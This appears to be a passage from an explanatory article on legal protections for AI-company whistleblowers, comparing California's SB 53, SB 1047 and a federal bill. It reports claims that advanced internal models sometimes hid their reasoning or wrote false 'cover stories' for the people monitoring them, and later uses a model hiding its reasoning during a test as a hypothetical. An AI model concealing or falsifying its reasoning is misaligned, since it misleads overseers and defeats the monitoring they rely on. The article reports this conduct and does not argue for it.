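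One of their worries was monitoring. Researchers have tried to catch dangerous behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people watching.

Several employees said executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared the executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

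Two dozen sources are too few to show what most employees think, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But competition explains their accounts better than politics does, because they feared the pursuit of profit. The accounts also show that employees with serious concerns could reach the public, though mostly anonymously. AIWI has likewise collected summaries of 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, involving staff at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

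### What whistleblower laws protect

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. The Right to Warn signers made this point in 2024, and California legislators expanded the protections in SB 1047 shortly afterward, The Markup reported. Newsom vetoed that bill, but SB 53 revived the idea.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), lawyers warned California against protecting reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies. Such a rule would give companies a reason to write weaker policies, because a company that promised less would leave its employees fewer violations to report. The lawyers recommended basing protection on how serious and likely the danger was, as some federal laws and an Illinois law already do.

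SB 53 largely follows that advice. As the Future of Life Institute noted, it protects reports of violations and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, much as the Right to Warn signers had asked. These legal protections are more secure than a voluntary promise such as OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation but which the company can rewrite.

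SB 53's main weakness is its narrow definition of who is protected from retaliation. Its special protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Suppose a model hides its reasoning during a test, and a safety researcher employed by the company reasonably believes this creates a specific danger of catastrophe. SB 53 protects the researcher from retaliation for reporting it to the attorney general or a manager, but would not protect a contractor who ran the same test. It also would not protect the researcher if the likely harm were 30 deaths, which is below its threshold for a catastrophe. Other California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but the company in this example may have broken no law.

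In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, joined members of both parties in introducing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

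Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives the same protection to someone who goes to the press. Mills' sources and Coxon, who posted on X, would have had to rely on other laws or on their employers' restraint. Neither measure would help an outside group such as Encode fight a subpoena, or make a future employer hire someone known as a doomer. The Right to Warn signers wanted employees to be free to publish as a last resort. Companies can fairly object that publishing some confidential details, such as how to get around a model's safeguards, would help criminals, so a law that protected publication would have to exclude those details.
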